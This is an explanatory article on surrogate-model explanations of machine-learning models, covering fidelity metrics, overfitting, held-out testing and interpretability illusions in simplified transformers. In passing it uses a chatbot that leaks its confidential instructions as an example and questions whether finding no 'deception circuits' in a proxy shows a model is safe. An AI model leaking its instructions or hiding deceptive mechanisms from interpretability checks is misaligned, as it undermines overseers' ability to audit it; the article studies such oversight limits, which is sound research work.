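# When an explanation comes from an overfit surrogate of the model being explained

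## What does it mean to explain a model through a surrogate, and how can the surrogate overfit?

A surrogate model stands in for another model that is too complicated to read or that its owner keeps closed. People study the surrogate, which is simpler or more open and gives similar answers, and apply what they find to the original. Here the original, or *target model*, is $f$, the *surrogate* is $g$, and the explanation is whatever someone reads off $g$. Suppose $f$ is a bank's neural network for loan applications and $g$ is a decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions) that gives nearly the same verdicts. The explanation might then be the tree's top question, whether the applicant's income is above 20,000.

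In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, the philosopher Páez calls such surrogates "models of models". A toy model in physics, such as Boyle's law, describes a gas, just as the full theory behind it does, but a surrogate describes another model. It succeeds by agreeing with that model, whether or not that model is correct.

### The two inferences

Explaining the bank's network $f$ through the tree $g$ requires two inferences. The first is that $f$ and $g$ give the same verdict on the same application. The second is that what is true of $g$'s workings is also true of $f$'s. The first inference is enough to predict that the network will turn down the applicants the tree turns down, but the claim that the network itself puts income first requires the second as well. *Fidelity* usually refers to how closely the outputs match on a stated set of inputs, and *faithfulness*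 to whether the explanation is true of the target's own workings.

Anyone who can run both a surrogate and its target can check whether they match, but only on the inputs they try. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, distinguishes surrogates that must equal their target at every point of the domain from surrogates whose agreement is based on a finite set of points. A language model's domain is every possible text, so in practice its surrogates are of the second type. Their agreement with the model may not carry over to new inputs of the same kind. Even if it does, it may not carry over to *out-of-distribution* inputs, meaning inputs of a kind that the fitting examples did not include.

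Inferences about how the model works are harder to justify. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, identified the premise that would justify them and named it the Model Assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They found that much work on evaluating explanations relies on this assumption, and left the debate over its merits to others. Half of it is false for computer programs in general, because two programs can produce the same outputs in different ways. One program can add up the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ one at a time, while another computes $n(n+1)/2$. Their outputs agree for every $n$, so comparing outputs can't distinguish them, yet "it loops $n$ times" is true only of the first. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) makes the same distinction between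 external fidelity, which is agreement in outputs, and internal fidelity, which is notably hard to assess.

The other half of the assumption holds, and it matters a lot for overfitting. If $g$ and $f$ give different outputs on some input, then $g$ did not reach its output the way $f$ did. Matching outputs on an input are therefore necessary, but not enough, to infer that $g$ works as $f$ does there.

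Not everyone wants to draw both inferences from a surrogate. Páez argues that a surrogate need not resemble its target in structure, since the two may be different types of algorithm and may not use the same features. Many different surrogates can also match one target equally well. On this view, a surrogate is worth having if it helps people use the target and act on its decisions. That seems right for a doctor who wants to know which patients a risk model will flag. But it only removes the requirement that the surrogate show how the model works. The doctor still needs the surrogate tree to agree with the risk model on next week's patients, which an overfit tree will not do reliably.

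### Kinds of surrogate, and where they came from

The oldest kind of surrogate is a decision tree or linear model fitted to $f$'s answers, which a person can read directly. A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict some property, such as whether a sentence is true, from $f$'s internal activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes an input. A distilled *student* is a usually smaller network that learns to imitate a *teacher*. A *transcoder* is a wide network, with few units active at a time, that learns to reproduce what one layer of $f$ does to its input. An open stand-in is a model with public weights that researchers examine because they cannot examine the closed one. It may never have been fitted to the closed model, and Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, found that models that give the same answer often differ in why they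 give it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats every explanation of a network as a surrogate, a simpler description built to answer chosen questions about the system.

The literature review *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) dates attempts to extract readable rules from neural networks to the late 1980s. Several early methods searched for the rules. In 1994, Craven and Shavlik's *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* treated the task as a learning problem. Because running a network takes little computation, many inputs can be put through it and rules fitted to its outputs. Their tree-building program TREPAN, described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, produced trees of at most 15 questions. Across four datasets, these trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of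 test examples.

In 2006 Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil used the same method to save computation. They called it "model compression" and trained one small network to imitate a large ensemble of models. According to Ba and Caruana's *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, the small network could have 1,000 times fewer parameters (adjustable numbers) and was often just as accurate. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues popularised the name *distillation* for this kind of training in 2015. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) brought the idea back to explanation with LIME, which fits a small linear model to $f$'s outputs near a single input.

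### Fitting and overfitting

Fitting a surrogate is a trade between agreement and simplicity. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* gives the general form, here with $f$ for the target:

$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; L(g, f) + \lambda R(g)$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the set of surrogates under consideration, such as all decision trees. $L$ measures how far $g$'s outputs are from $f$'s, $R$ measures how complex $g$ is, and $\lambda$ controls how heavily complexity is penalized. In practice, $L$ is a sum over particular inputs, called the *training set* or fitting examples. Careful builders also set aside a *held-out set* of inputs that they don't use to fit $g$ or to choose between versions of it. Agreement between $g$ and $f$ on this set estimates how well $g$ will match $f$ on new inputs of the same kind.

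Some inputs are kept back from fitting because of *capacity*, the range of patterns that a class of models can match. Take ten points along a gentle curve. A straight line has two adjustable numbers and will miss most of the points. A polynomial of degree nine has ten, enough to pass exactly through any ten points with different x-values, even random ones, so its perfect fit is no evidence that it will predict an eleventh. A surrogate *overfits* when it matches the target on the fitting examples through details that do not carry over to other inputs. *Memorisation* is the extreme case, in which the surrogate stores the answers to particular examples. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly argues that when several incompatible explanations fit equally well, the chance of finding a spurious one grows with the size and complexity of the set searched.

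In ordinary machine learning, the training examples come from the world and can contain mistakes. If a clerk enters the wrong diagnosis, a flexible enough model will reproduce the error. A surrogate is instead fitted to labels supplied by $f$, which are always correct as a record of what $f$ does. They can still be wrong about the world, and Burger (2026) points out in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* that a surrogate may then faithfully reproduce $f$'s error.

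The model being explained can also label as many new inputs as the surrogate needs. A conventional tree-building algorithm chooses its lowest questions using very few examples, because each question splits the remaining data into smaller groups. TREPAN generates new inputs that match the answers leading to that point in the tree, uses the network to label them, and considers at least 1,000 examples before choosing each new question.

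The remaining causes of overfitting are too few queries for $g$'s capacity and too narrow a range of queries. Ba and Caruana faced a shortage of queries when they trained shallow networks to imitate ensembles of deep ones. For speech, they had no new recordings and reused the 1.1 million training examples, which they blame for part of the remaining gap between the shallow networks and their teachers. For images, they could add a million unlabelled pictures to the original 50,000. They write that imitation works best with a very large unlabelled set whose inputs avoid the training points that the teacher has probably overfit. They also found that a shallow network trained on the teacher's scores tended not to overfit, while a network of the same size trained on the original labels did. Adding more queries of the same kind does not fix a range that is too narrow. For example, a million English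 prompts do not determine how $g$ responds to Turkish ones.

Labels obtained by querying the model are not always clean or unlimited. A language model that samples its words at random may answer the same prompt in different ways, so a single reply is a noisy label, though asking repeatedly averages the noise out. Queries can cost money, or the model's owner may limit them. For a probe, the labels usually come from people and $f$ supplies only the activations, so the labels can contain ordinary human errors. Builders also do not always make all the queries they could. Páez notes that many easily understood surrogates overfit and are less accurate than the models they imitate.

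### A lookup table for refusals

Suppose $f$ is a chatbot that refuses 10% of prompts. An auditor sends it 1,000 prompts, gets about 100 refusals, and stores every prompt with its answer in a table. The surrogate $g$ uses this table to return the stored answer for any prompt in it, and returns "comply" for every other prompt.

On the fitting prompts, $g$ agrees with $f$ 100% of the time. New prompts will almost never repeat a stored one word for word, so $g$ returns "comply" for almost all of them, which matches $f$ about 90% of the time but misses essentially every refusal. A program with no table that always returns "comply" would match $f$ just as often, so the table has zero skill when scored against that program as the reference, as Burger proposes. The table could tell an auditor only that $g$ refuses prompt 17, for example, because prompt 17 is on the list. Another 1,000 queries would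 lengthen the list but leave agreement on new prompts at about 90%.

A table is clearly not an explanation, but an overfit decision tree can look like one. An auditor could instead fit a tree that can ask whether a prompt contains any given word. With enough questions, the tree can separate each of the 100 refused prompts from the rest by incidental words, such as "Tuesday" or "cousin". This tree also scores 100% on the fitting prompts, and it yields an apparent finding, "prompts that mention Tuesday get refused", which is true of $g$ but false of $f$. On new prompts it may do worse than the table. If the tree and $f$ each refuse one new prompt in ten, independently of each other, they agree on $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$ of them.

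### Four cases

In the refusal example, **only the surrogate memorises**. The sign of this is that the surrogate agrees with the target much more closely on the fitting examples than on new ones. The explanation then describes only the surrogate, $g$.

Suppose instead that the chatbot $f$ only checks each prompt against a stored blocklist. Then **both memorise**, and a surrogate that has stored the same strings is faithful. "It refused because the prompt is on the list" is the correct explanation, and a rule about harmful intent would be false. Showing that a surrogate memorises is therefore not enough to show that it is unfaithful. One also has to know whether the target memorises the same inputs. Neural networks do overfit some of their training examples, which is why Ba and Caruana prefer to query them on other inputs. One can easily test whether the chatbot memorises by rewording a refused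 prompt slightly and sending it again. If it no longer refuses, that is evidence that $f$ stores strings; if it refuses every rewording, only $g$ was storing them.

**The surrogate may also be too simple.** In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small neural network on slightly noisy data from the curve $y = x \sin x$, for $x$ between −4 and 4, and then fitted a straight line to the network's outputs. Eshbaugh's "linearity score" is the $R^2$ between network and line, or the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the line accounts for. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The network scored 0.98 on the data, but the line scored −0.01 on the network, because the curve is symmetric about zero and the best line through it is nearly flat. This surrogate is underfit. It fails as badly on the examples used to fit it as on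 new ones, and it needs more capacity, not less as the lookup table does.

Eshbaugh's result on medical insurance costs is a subtler example of the same problem. The network reached an $R^2$ of 0.87 on the actual costs, against 0.78 for a linear regression trained on them directly, so it had found some real structure that a line misses. A linear surrogate matched the network's predictions with an $R^2$ of 0.92 but reached only 0.67 on the actual costs, worse than the plain regression. It could at most have tied with the regression on the same data, because least squares picks the best line for whatever it is fitted to. More importantly, the surrogate accounts for nearly all of the network's behaviour, but the 8% it misses includes the structure that made the network more accurate than the regression.

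In the remaining case, **the surrogate matches the target, but the target misses the structure of the data**. Eshbaugh's third experiment comes closest to this. Eshbaugh trained a network on Californian house prices from the middle 80% of the income range and tested it on the richest 10%. The network's root-mean-square error rose from 0.52 to 0.93, while the linear surrogate's agreement with it ($R^2$) stayed at about 0.65. The surrogate even predicted prices better than the network in that range, with an error of about 0.84. The drop in the network's accuracy could not be detected from the surrogate's agreement with it. An $R^2$ of 0.65 leaves about a third of the network's variation unexplained, so "high fidelity" would overstate the match, and the study covers only three small networks and linear surrogates. The point holds regardless of these numbers, because comparing $g$ with $f$ does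 not check either against the data.

The surrogate is not at fault in this last case, which can be the best reason to build one. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% held-out accuracy. The surrogate showed that the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out messages came from the same collection, so the accuracy score did not reveal the problem. Removing the message headers did not fix the classifier, which then picked up the names of prolific posters, such as "Keith".

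## How is agreement between surrogate and model measured, and what does a held-out score prove?

A fidelity score means little without the formula used to compute it. Eshbaugh's 0.92 for the insurance surrogate is an $R^2$, while TREPAN's 85.7% to 95.9% is a share of matching answers, so the scores can't be ranked against each other. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) sorted the metrics from 362 publications on evaluating explanations into 41 groups and found no consensus on which to use.

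The formulas below all compare the outputs of the surrogate and the model. DFKI, a German AI research centre, has an online catalogue of metrics that lists separate tests for similarity of reasoning. These tests compare explanations of the two models.

### What each formula leaves out

*Top-1 agreement* is the share of inputs on which target and surrogate give the same most probable answer. Write $p_f(y \mid x)$ for the probability that $f$ gives to answer $y$ on input $x$, and $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ for a quantity that is 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. On inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

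$$A = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\Big\{ \arg\max_y \, p_f(y \mid x_i) = \arg\max_y \, p_g(y \mid x_i) \Big\}$$

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) use this measure for distilled students in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, and Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023) use it for small decision trees in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*. It needs only the answers, so it works on a closed model, but it ignores the probabilities. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) show how much information this can lose in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two models that split a yes-or-no question 49–51 and 51–49 count as disagreeing, while two that split it 99–1 and 51–49 count as agreeing.

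If the target $f$ samples its answers at random, two runs on the same prompt can differ. For example, if $f$ refuses a certain prompt 30% of the time, two runs match on that prompt only $0.3^2 + 0.7^2 = 58\%$ of the time. The sensible baseline for $g$'s agreement with $f$ is therefore the agreement between two runs of $f$, not 100%.

*Average KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) uses all the probabilities:

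$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_y p_f(y \mid x_i) \, \log \frac{p_f(y \mid x_i)}{p_g(y \mid x_i)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, the 49–51 and 51–49 pair scores 0.0008. The other pair scores 0.62 if the confident model is the target and 1.57 if it is the surrogate, because the formula weights each answer by the target's probability for it. A KL figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model was the target. A closed model that returns only text also doesn't provide the probabilities needed for the calculation.

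For a target that outputs numbers, such as prices, the usual measure is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - g(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - \bar f\,\big)^2}$$

where $\bar f$ is the average of the target's outputs on the test inputs. The denominator grows with the spread of those outputs, so the score depends on which inputs the tester picked. A surrogate with a root-mean-square error of 1,000 dollars scores 0.99 if the target's predictions have a standard deviation of 10,000 dollars, and 0.75 if they have one of 2,000. Adding some mansions to a test set of ordinary houses can raise $R^2$ without any improvement in $g$. Munoz and colleagues avoid this by dividing each error by the larger of the two outputs and subtracting the average from 1. Their version has its own oddity, which is that a prediction of 1 cent against 2 cents counts as badly as 100 dollars against 200.

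All these averages can hide a failure on an uncommon kind of answer. *Per-class fidelity* looks at one answer $c$ at a time. With $f(x)$ now standing for the target's top answer:

$$A_c = \frac{\text{number of inputs with } f(x_i) = c \text{ and } g(x_i) = c}{\text{number of inputs with } f(x_i) = c}$$

The lookup table for refusals scores 100% on "comply" and about zero on "refuse", but its overall score of 90% hides this difference. $A_c$ does not count false alarms. A surrogate that refuses everything scores 100% on refusals, so one also needs the share of $g$'s refusals that $f$ refuses too.

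Finally, some measures subtract the agreement that would arise by luck. The best known is Cohen's $\kappa$, which *HumanVQA* (2026) uses to compare image-reading models with people:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k P(f = k)\, P(g = k)$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each model gave each answer as often as it does now but ignored the input. $\kappa$ is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. The lookup table always answers "comply" on new prompts, so $p_e = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$. Its observed agreement is also 0.9, so $\kappa$ is 0. The tree that refuses prompts mentioning "Tuesday" also has a $\kappa$ of 0, because its observed and expected agreement are both 0.82.

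### Ten prompts in 10,000

Unbalanced answers matter most for the behaviours that safety researchers most want explained, because these are often rare. Suppose a chatbot reveals its confidential instructions on 10 of 10,000 test prompts, while the surrogate never does but agrees with the chatbot on every other prompt. Top-1 agreement is $9{,}990 / 10{,}000 = 99.9\%$, but agreement on the 10 prompts where the chatbot leaks its instructions is $0/10$. An explanation of the leaks drawn from this surrogate would be based on a model that does not leak.

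Missing the leak barely raises the surrogate's average KL divergence. Suppose the chatbot gives the leak a probability of 0.99 on those ten prompts, the surrogate gives it 0.01, and their probabilities are identical elsewhere. The divergence is 4.5 on each of the ten prompts, but the average over all 10,000 is only 0.0045. If the chatbot instead split its probability 50–50 between two outputs on every prompt and the surrogate split it 55–45, the average would be slightly worse, at 0.005, even though that error would be harmless for most purposes.

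Cohen's $\kappa$ does reveal the failure, since $p_e$ is also 99.9% and the score is 0. But the score depends on very few prompts. If the surrogate reproduced four of the ten leaks, $\kappa$ would be 0.57, and one more would raise it to 0.67. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) reports that a close relative of $\kappa$ is similarly too noisy in practice to distinguish one model from another. It recommends bootstrapping, which means recomputing the score on many random resamples of the test set and reporting the range.

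The table compares this case with the two surrogates from the refusal example. The last row shows two unrelated models. Each answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent. The correct answer is "yes" for half of the questions.

| Pair | Top-1 agreement | Agreement on the target's rarer answer | Cohen's $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table and chatbot that refuses 10% | 90% | about 0% | 0 |
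| Overfit tree and the same chatbot | 82% | 10% | 0 |
| Surrogate that never leaks and chatbot that leaks 0.1% | 99.9% | 0% | 0 |
| Two unconnected models, each 95% accurate | 90.5% | 90.5% (either answer) | 0.81 |

### Agreement without imitation

Two unconnected models can agree on most inputs simply because both are usually right. Stanton and colleagues illustrate this with three separately trained models whose accuracies are 55%, 75% and 95%. The best model is right and the worst is wrong on at least 40% of inputs, so those two agree on at most 60%. The 75% and 95% models can disagree only where at least one of them errs, which is at most $25\% + 5\% = 30\%$ of inputs, so they agree on at least 70%. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) gives the general rule that disagreement cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates. Judged by agreement alone, the 75% model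 is therefore a better copy of the 95% model than the 55% model is, even though all three were trained separately.

The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes one correction, which locates the observed disagreement within the range that the two models' accuracies allow. If the accuracies are 75% and 95%, the disagreement can only be between 20% and 30%.

Equal accuracy is poor evidence of agreement. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) studied language models whose parameters had been rounded to save memory. They show that if the original and rounded models are each right on 60% of questions, the share that both get right can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. This matters for surrogates because Munoz and colleagues also propose a measure, performance degradation, that compares only the two accuracies. A surrogate can score perfectly on it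 while giving different answers from the target on most inputs.

Error consistency, the relative of $\kappa$ mentioned above, tries to remove the effect of accuracy directly. It counts two models as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong, and takes chance agreement from their accuracies $a_f$ and $a_g$:

$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_f\, a_g + (1 - a_f)(1 - a_g)$$

For the unconnected 95% models, this is 90.5%, which equals their actual agreement, so their error consistency is 0, whereas their $\kappa$ was 0.81. Goel and colleagues object that the measure counts two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores probabilities. Their replacement, CAPA, defines observed agreement as the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. They built it to detect models that share mistakes, and it suits that purpose better than testing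 a copy. If a model always gives 80% to the correct one of two options, its observed agreement with an exact duplicate is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$. CAPA's chance agreement is also 68%, so the duplicate scores 0.

All these corrections need a way to model lucky guesses, but the lucky guesses of real models are not independent of each other. A blurry photograph, for example, is hard for every network. *Accuracy Measures for the Comparison of Classifiers* (2012) calls correction for chance an open debate and suggests that doing it properly would require a separate model of lucky guesses for each algorithm, which may be impossible.

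Stanton and colleagues test whether a student model's agreement with its teacher reflects what it learned from that teacher. They train a student $s$ to imitate a teacher $t$, and a second student $s'$ by the same procedure on an unrelated teacher. If $s'$ agrees with $t$ about as often as $s$ does, then the agreement between $s$ and $t$ comes from general competence at the task, not from anything specific to $t$. In their image experiments, the second student's rate of agreement with $t$ was often close to the first's.

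The agreement expected by chance, calculated from two networks' accuracy, can be far lower than the agreement measured with a control network. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) used a control with the teacher's design, starting weights and training data, but trained it on the data in a different order and without the teacher's answers. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, the teacher and the control were each right about 60% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would agree on roughly 37% of the test images. They agreed on 84.7%, and a student trained on the teacher's answers agreed with the teacher on 84.9%. Without the control, 84.9% would make the student look like a fairly good copy, but it is only 0.2 percentage points above the control's agreement.

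The same experiment works for a decision tree. To find out how much the bank's tree depends on the bank's particular network, one can train another network on the same loan records, fit a second tree to it, and measure how well that tree predicts the first network. If the second tree does as well as the first, the question about income at the top of the first tree may come from the loan records and have little to do with this network. The first tree would still predict the network's verdicts as well as before, but its fidelity would be weaker evidence about this network in particular.

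Another way to discount shared competence is to look at the target's mistakes. Mason-Williams and colleagues report agreement separately for inputs where the teacher is right and where it is wrong. If a target is 95% accurate, a surrogate with 96% agreement might match 99% of its correct answers and only 39% of its errors. Any competent model will reproduce most of the correct answers, so agreement on the errors is more informative. Goel and colleagues cite the argument that models with similar mechanisms make similar mistakes. Shared mistakes are still weak evidence of similar mechanisms, because two quite different models can learn the same mistake from the same mislabelled examples.

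### What a clean test shows

Suppose the surrogate gives the target's answer on every one of $n$ held-out inputs. Let $p$ be the true share of such inputs on which the two disagree. If the inputs are independent draws, the probability of seeing no disagreement at all is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that probability to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

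If the surrogate and the model agree on all $n$ held-out inputs, the disagreement rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that no patient in a trial had, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. Agreement on all of 1,000 inputs gives a bound of about 0.3%. A bound of one in a million requires agreement on all of about three million inputs.

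A rate of 0.3% can still mean many disagreements. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a model's failure rate by its number of queries to estimate how many failures to expect in use. By the same arithmetic, a surrogate that passed a thousand-prompt test could still differ from its target on up to 30,000 of the next ten million requests, and the test results don't identify which ones.

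In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) partly avoid the need for huge samples. They estimate the probability that each test query produces a bad behaviour, even when it usually does not, and extrapolate from the largest of these probabilities. Their forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. One could try the same with the probability that $g$ and $f$ disagree, but this would need repeated sampling from the target or access to its probabilities, and it assumes that the trend in the largest probabilities continues beyond the tested queries.

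For rare behaviours, $n$ should be the number of times the behaviour occurs. The chatbot in the earlier example leaks its instructions on 10 of 10,000 prompts, and a better surrogate might reproduce all ten leaks. Ten is too few for the $3/n$ shortcut, but the exact formula gives $1 - 0.05^{1/10} = 26\%$. So even with a perfect score on 10,000 prompts, this surrogate could still miss about a quarter of the leaks on other prompts. Cutting that to 3% takes about 100 leaks, or 100,000 ordinary prompts. Collecting prompts that are likely to cause leaks and reporting agreement on the leaks alone takes fewer prompts, but the result then applies only to leaks that such prompts can cause.

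### How a held-out set stops being held out

The $3/n$ bound assumes that the test inputs are independent and that nobody used them to fit or choose the surrogate. Both assumptions fail easily, often without anyone noticing.

Near-duplicates are the simplest case. The refusal table could be changed to return the answer stored with the most similar prompt on its list. If half the held-out prompts are rewordings of stored ones, and the chatbot answers a rewording as it answered the original, the table matches the chatbot on all of that half. On the other half, which are new, it refuses a tenth of prompts more or less at random. There it matches the chatbot on 82% of prompts and catches 10% of refusals, with a $\kappa$ of 0. Over all the held-out prompts, it matches on 91% and catches 55% of refusals, with a $\kappa$ of 0.5. None of the measures above protects against this, because the fault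 is in the inputs. The 91% is a good estimate of future agreement only if half of future prompts are also rewordings of the stored ones.

The same problem is harder to spot when test prompts are built from templates. Suppose an auditor writes 50 templates, such as a request for a reference letter, and fills each with 20 names to make 1,000 prompts. Holding out 200 rows at random leaves some rows from nearly every template in the fitting set. A surrogate that stores one answer per template will pass all 200 if the names make no difference to the target. The rule of three would then put disagreement below 1.5%, but the test contained no new templates. The auditor should hold out whole templates instead. If ten are held out and there are no disagreements, the upper bound on the share of new templates that cause a disagreement is 26%, because there are only ten independent trials.

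Choosing among surrogates by their test scores also spoils the test set. A surrogate that disagrees with its target on 0.3% of inputs has about a 5% chance of agreeing with it on all 1,000 test inputs. Someone who tries 100 such surrogates, with different depths or random seeds, should expect about five perfect scores and will naturally report one of them. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates corrects for this. The bound on the disagreement rate then rises modestly, from 0.3% to $\ln(100/0.05)/1{,}000 = 0.76\%$. The correction does not cover the more common practice of reading the failures, adjusting the surrogate and testing it again, because the number of candidates then has no clear limit. Where the target is easy to query, it is better to choose the surrogate first and then have the target label a fresh test set.

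Some methods deliberately tune the surrogate on the prediction it is meant to explain. *BELLATREX* (Dedja, Nakano and colleagues, 2022) explains individual predictions of a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees (100 in the paper's experiments). For each prediction, the program keeps the trees whose outputs are closest to the forest's, groups similar ones together and shows the user one rule from each of at most three groups. The surrogate is a weighted average of those rules. The program has three settings with three options each. It tries all 27 combinations on the input being explained and keeps the one whose output is closest to the forest's.

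They tune the surrogate using the forest's own output and never the true labels, because this removes the need for a separate validation set and leaves more data for training the forest. This approach is sound as far as accuracy goes. No true label leaks into the surrogate, so comparing its predictions with the true labels remains a fair test, and across 24 binary classification datasets they found no statistically significant difference between its performance and the forest's. The surrogate's rules also come from the forest's own trees, so each rule is at least a real part of the model being explained.

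The fidelity score, however, is measured on the same input that was used to choose the settings. A surrogate that always outputs 0.73 has perfect fidelity on any input for which the forest outputs 0.73. Similarly, the selection can favor two or three rules that happen to average out to the right number but aren't typical of the other 97 or so trees. One check would be to keep the chosen rules fixed, apply them to other inputs that satisfy the same conditions, and see whether their predictions stay close to the forest's.

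## Why can a surrogate pass the held-out test and still mislead on unfamiliar inputs?

A held-out set can be large, free of duplicates and used only once, and still give no information about inputs unlike the ones in it. *Sampling error* comes from which examples happened to be drawn, as with the refusal tree's rule about "Tuesday", and held-out data from the same source will reveal it. *Missing coverage* means that the source never produces some kind of input that the surrogate will later be used on, such as Turkish prompts when all million prompts from the source are in English.

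Suppose we sample the target $f(x) = |x|$ only at positive $x$. The surrogate $g(x) = x$ then fits perfectly, including on held-out positive inputs. Its explanation, "the output rises with the input", is false for negative $x$, where the output falls as the input rises. At $x = -1$, the target gives 1 and the surrogate gives −1. On inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the surrogate's $R^2$ is −7, whereas always guessing the average output would give 0.

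The usual remedies for overfitting don't help here. Unlike the degree-nine polynomial, $g$ has no spare capacity to remove. A complexity penalty makes things worse because it favors $x$ over $|x|$, which is less simple but fits the sample equally well. A single query at $x = -1$ would show which of the two matches the model.

In general, suppose a share $w$ of future inputs is of a kind that the test set lacks. The overall rate of disagreement is then

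$$d = (1-w)\, d_{\text{tested}} + w\, d_{\text{new}}$$

If the surrogate matches the model on all 1,000 test inputs, the disagreement rate on inputs of that kind, $d_{\text{tested}}$, is below about 0.3%. But the rate on unfamiliar inputs, $d_{\text{new}}$, can be anything from 0 to 100%. If 5% of future inputs are unfamiliar, the overall rate could be as high as 5.3%, with nearly all the disagreement on those inputs.

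### Nested brackets

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues looked for such failures in small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained the transformers on strings of nested brackets such as `([]){}`, with 20 types of bracket and nesting up to ten levels deep. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent unclosed opening bracket and match its type.

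Each network had two layers with one *attention head* each. An attention head draws information from earlier positions in the string. It computes a list of numbers called a query for the current position and a list called a key for each earlier position, and it draws the most information from the positions whose keys best match the query. Plots of the queries and keys suggested that the first layer computes the nesting depth at each position and that the second uses depth to find the unclosed bracket.

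The surrogate was the same network with the second head's keys and queries simplified. Friedman and colleagues recorded these keys and queries on 1,000 training strings. In one version, they used singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the directions along which the keys and queries varied most, and kept only the first few of the 32. In another, they grouped the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster. Researchers like these methods because people can plot a few directions or label a few clusters.

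Each test set had 20,000 strings, which either repeated familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets with different bracket types, used new patterns, or nested brackets more deeply than in training. The original networks were almost perfect on new patterns and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting. With four directions kept, the surrogate's predictions matched the original's on nearly 100% of familiar patterns but differed considerably on new ones. With eight directions, it did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Clustering led to similar gaps. On new patterns, the simplified heads tended to attend to a bracket an even number of positions away from the right one. The simplification had preserved whether the depth was odd or even but blurred finer differences.

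Missing coverage explains only part of this. Ten brackets can form 42 balanced patterns and thirty can form about 9.7 million, so long patterns almost never repeat, and the familiar set contained only short strings. Friedman and colleagues also drew a plain random sample from the training source, leaving out exact repeats. Nearly all of its strings had new patterns, and the results on it almost equalled those on long strings with new patterns. An ordinary held-out set would therefore have shown that the four-direction surrogate was too simple even for the kind of string used to fit it. The real gap in coverage is nesting deeper than ten, which the training source never produces.

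### A surrogate that does better than its target

Another simplification, the "one-hot" surrogate built by Friedman and colleagues, used no data. The original head gives nearly all its attention to one bracket and spreads the rest thinly, while the surrogate gives all of it to the highest-scoring bracket. The surrogate closely matched the original on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. At those depths, the original sometimes scored the right bracket highest but still got the answer wrong because too much attention went to other brackets. An explanation based on the surrogate, "it looks up the last unclosed bracket", would predict successes that the network does not have.

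A surrogate can do better or worse than its target on unfamiliar inputs, so its performance is not a floor for the target's. In the bracket results, simplifying the same attention head in two ways produced errors in opposite directions. Someone who trusted the SVD version would conclude that the network cannot handle patterns that it handles well, which is a bad mistake if the ability is dangerous. Trusting the one-hot version would lead someone to rely on the network at depths where it fails. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, treats as an open question whether a target model is safe if researchers find no "deception circuits" in a simplified proxy. The bracket results are a reason to doubt that it is, since a simplification can delete something that the target has.

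Friedman and colleagues repeated the SVD test on somewhat larger networks, with four layers of four heads, that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the networks on Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep, then simplified one head at a time. On characters that the original network predicted correctly, the simplified version agreed with it more often in Java than in JavaScript, PHP or Go. Deeper nesting in Java had no discernible effect on agreement, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

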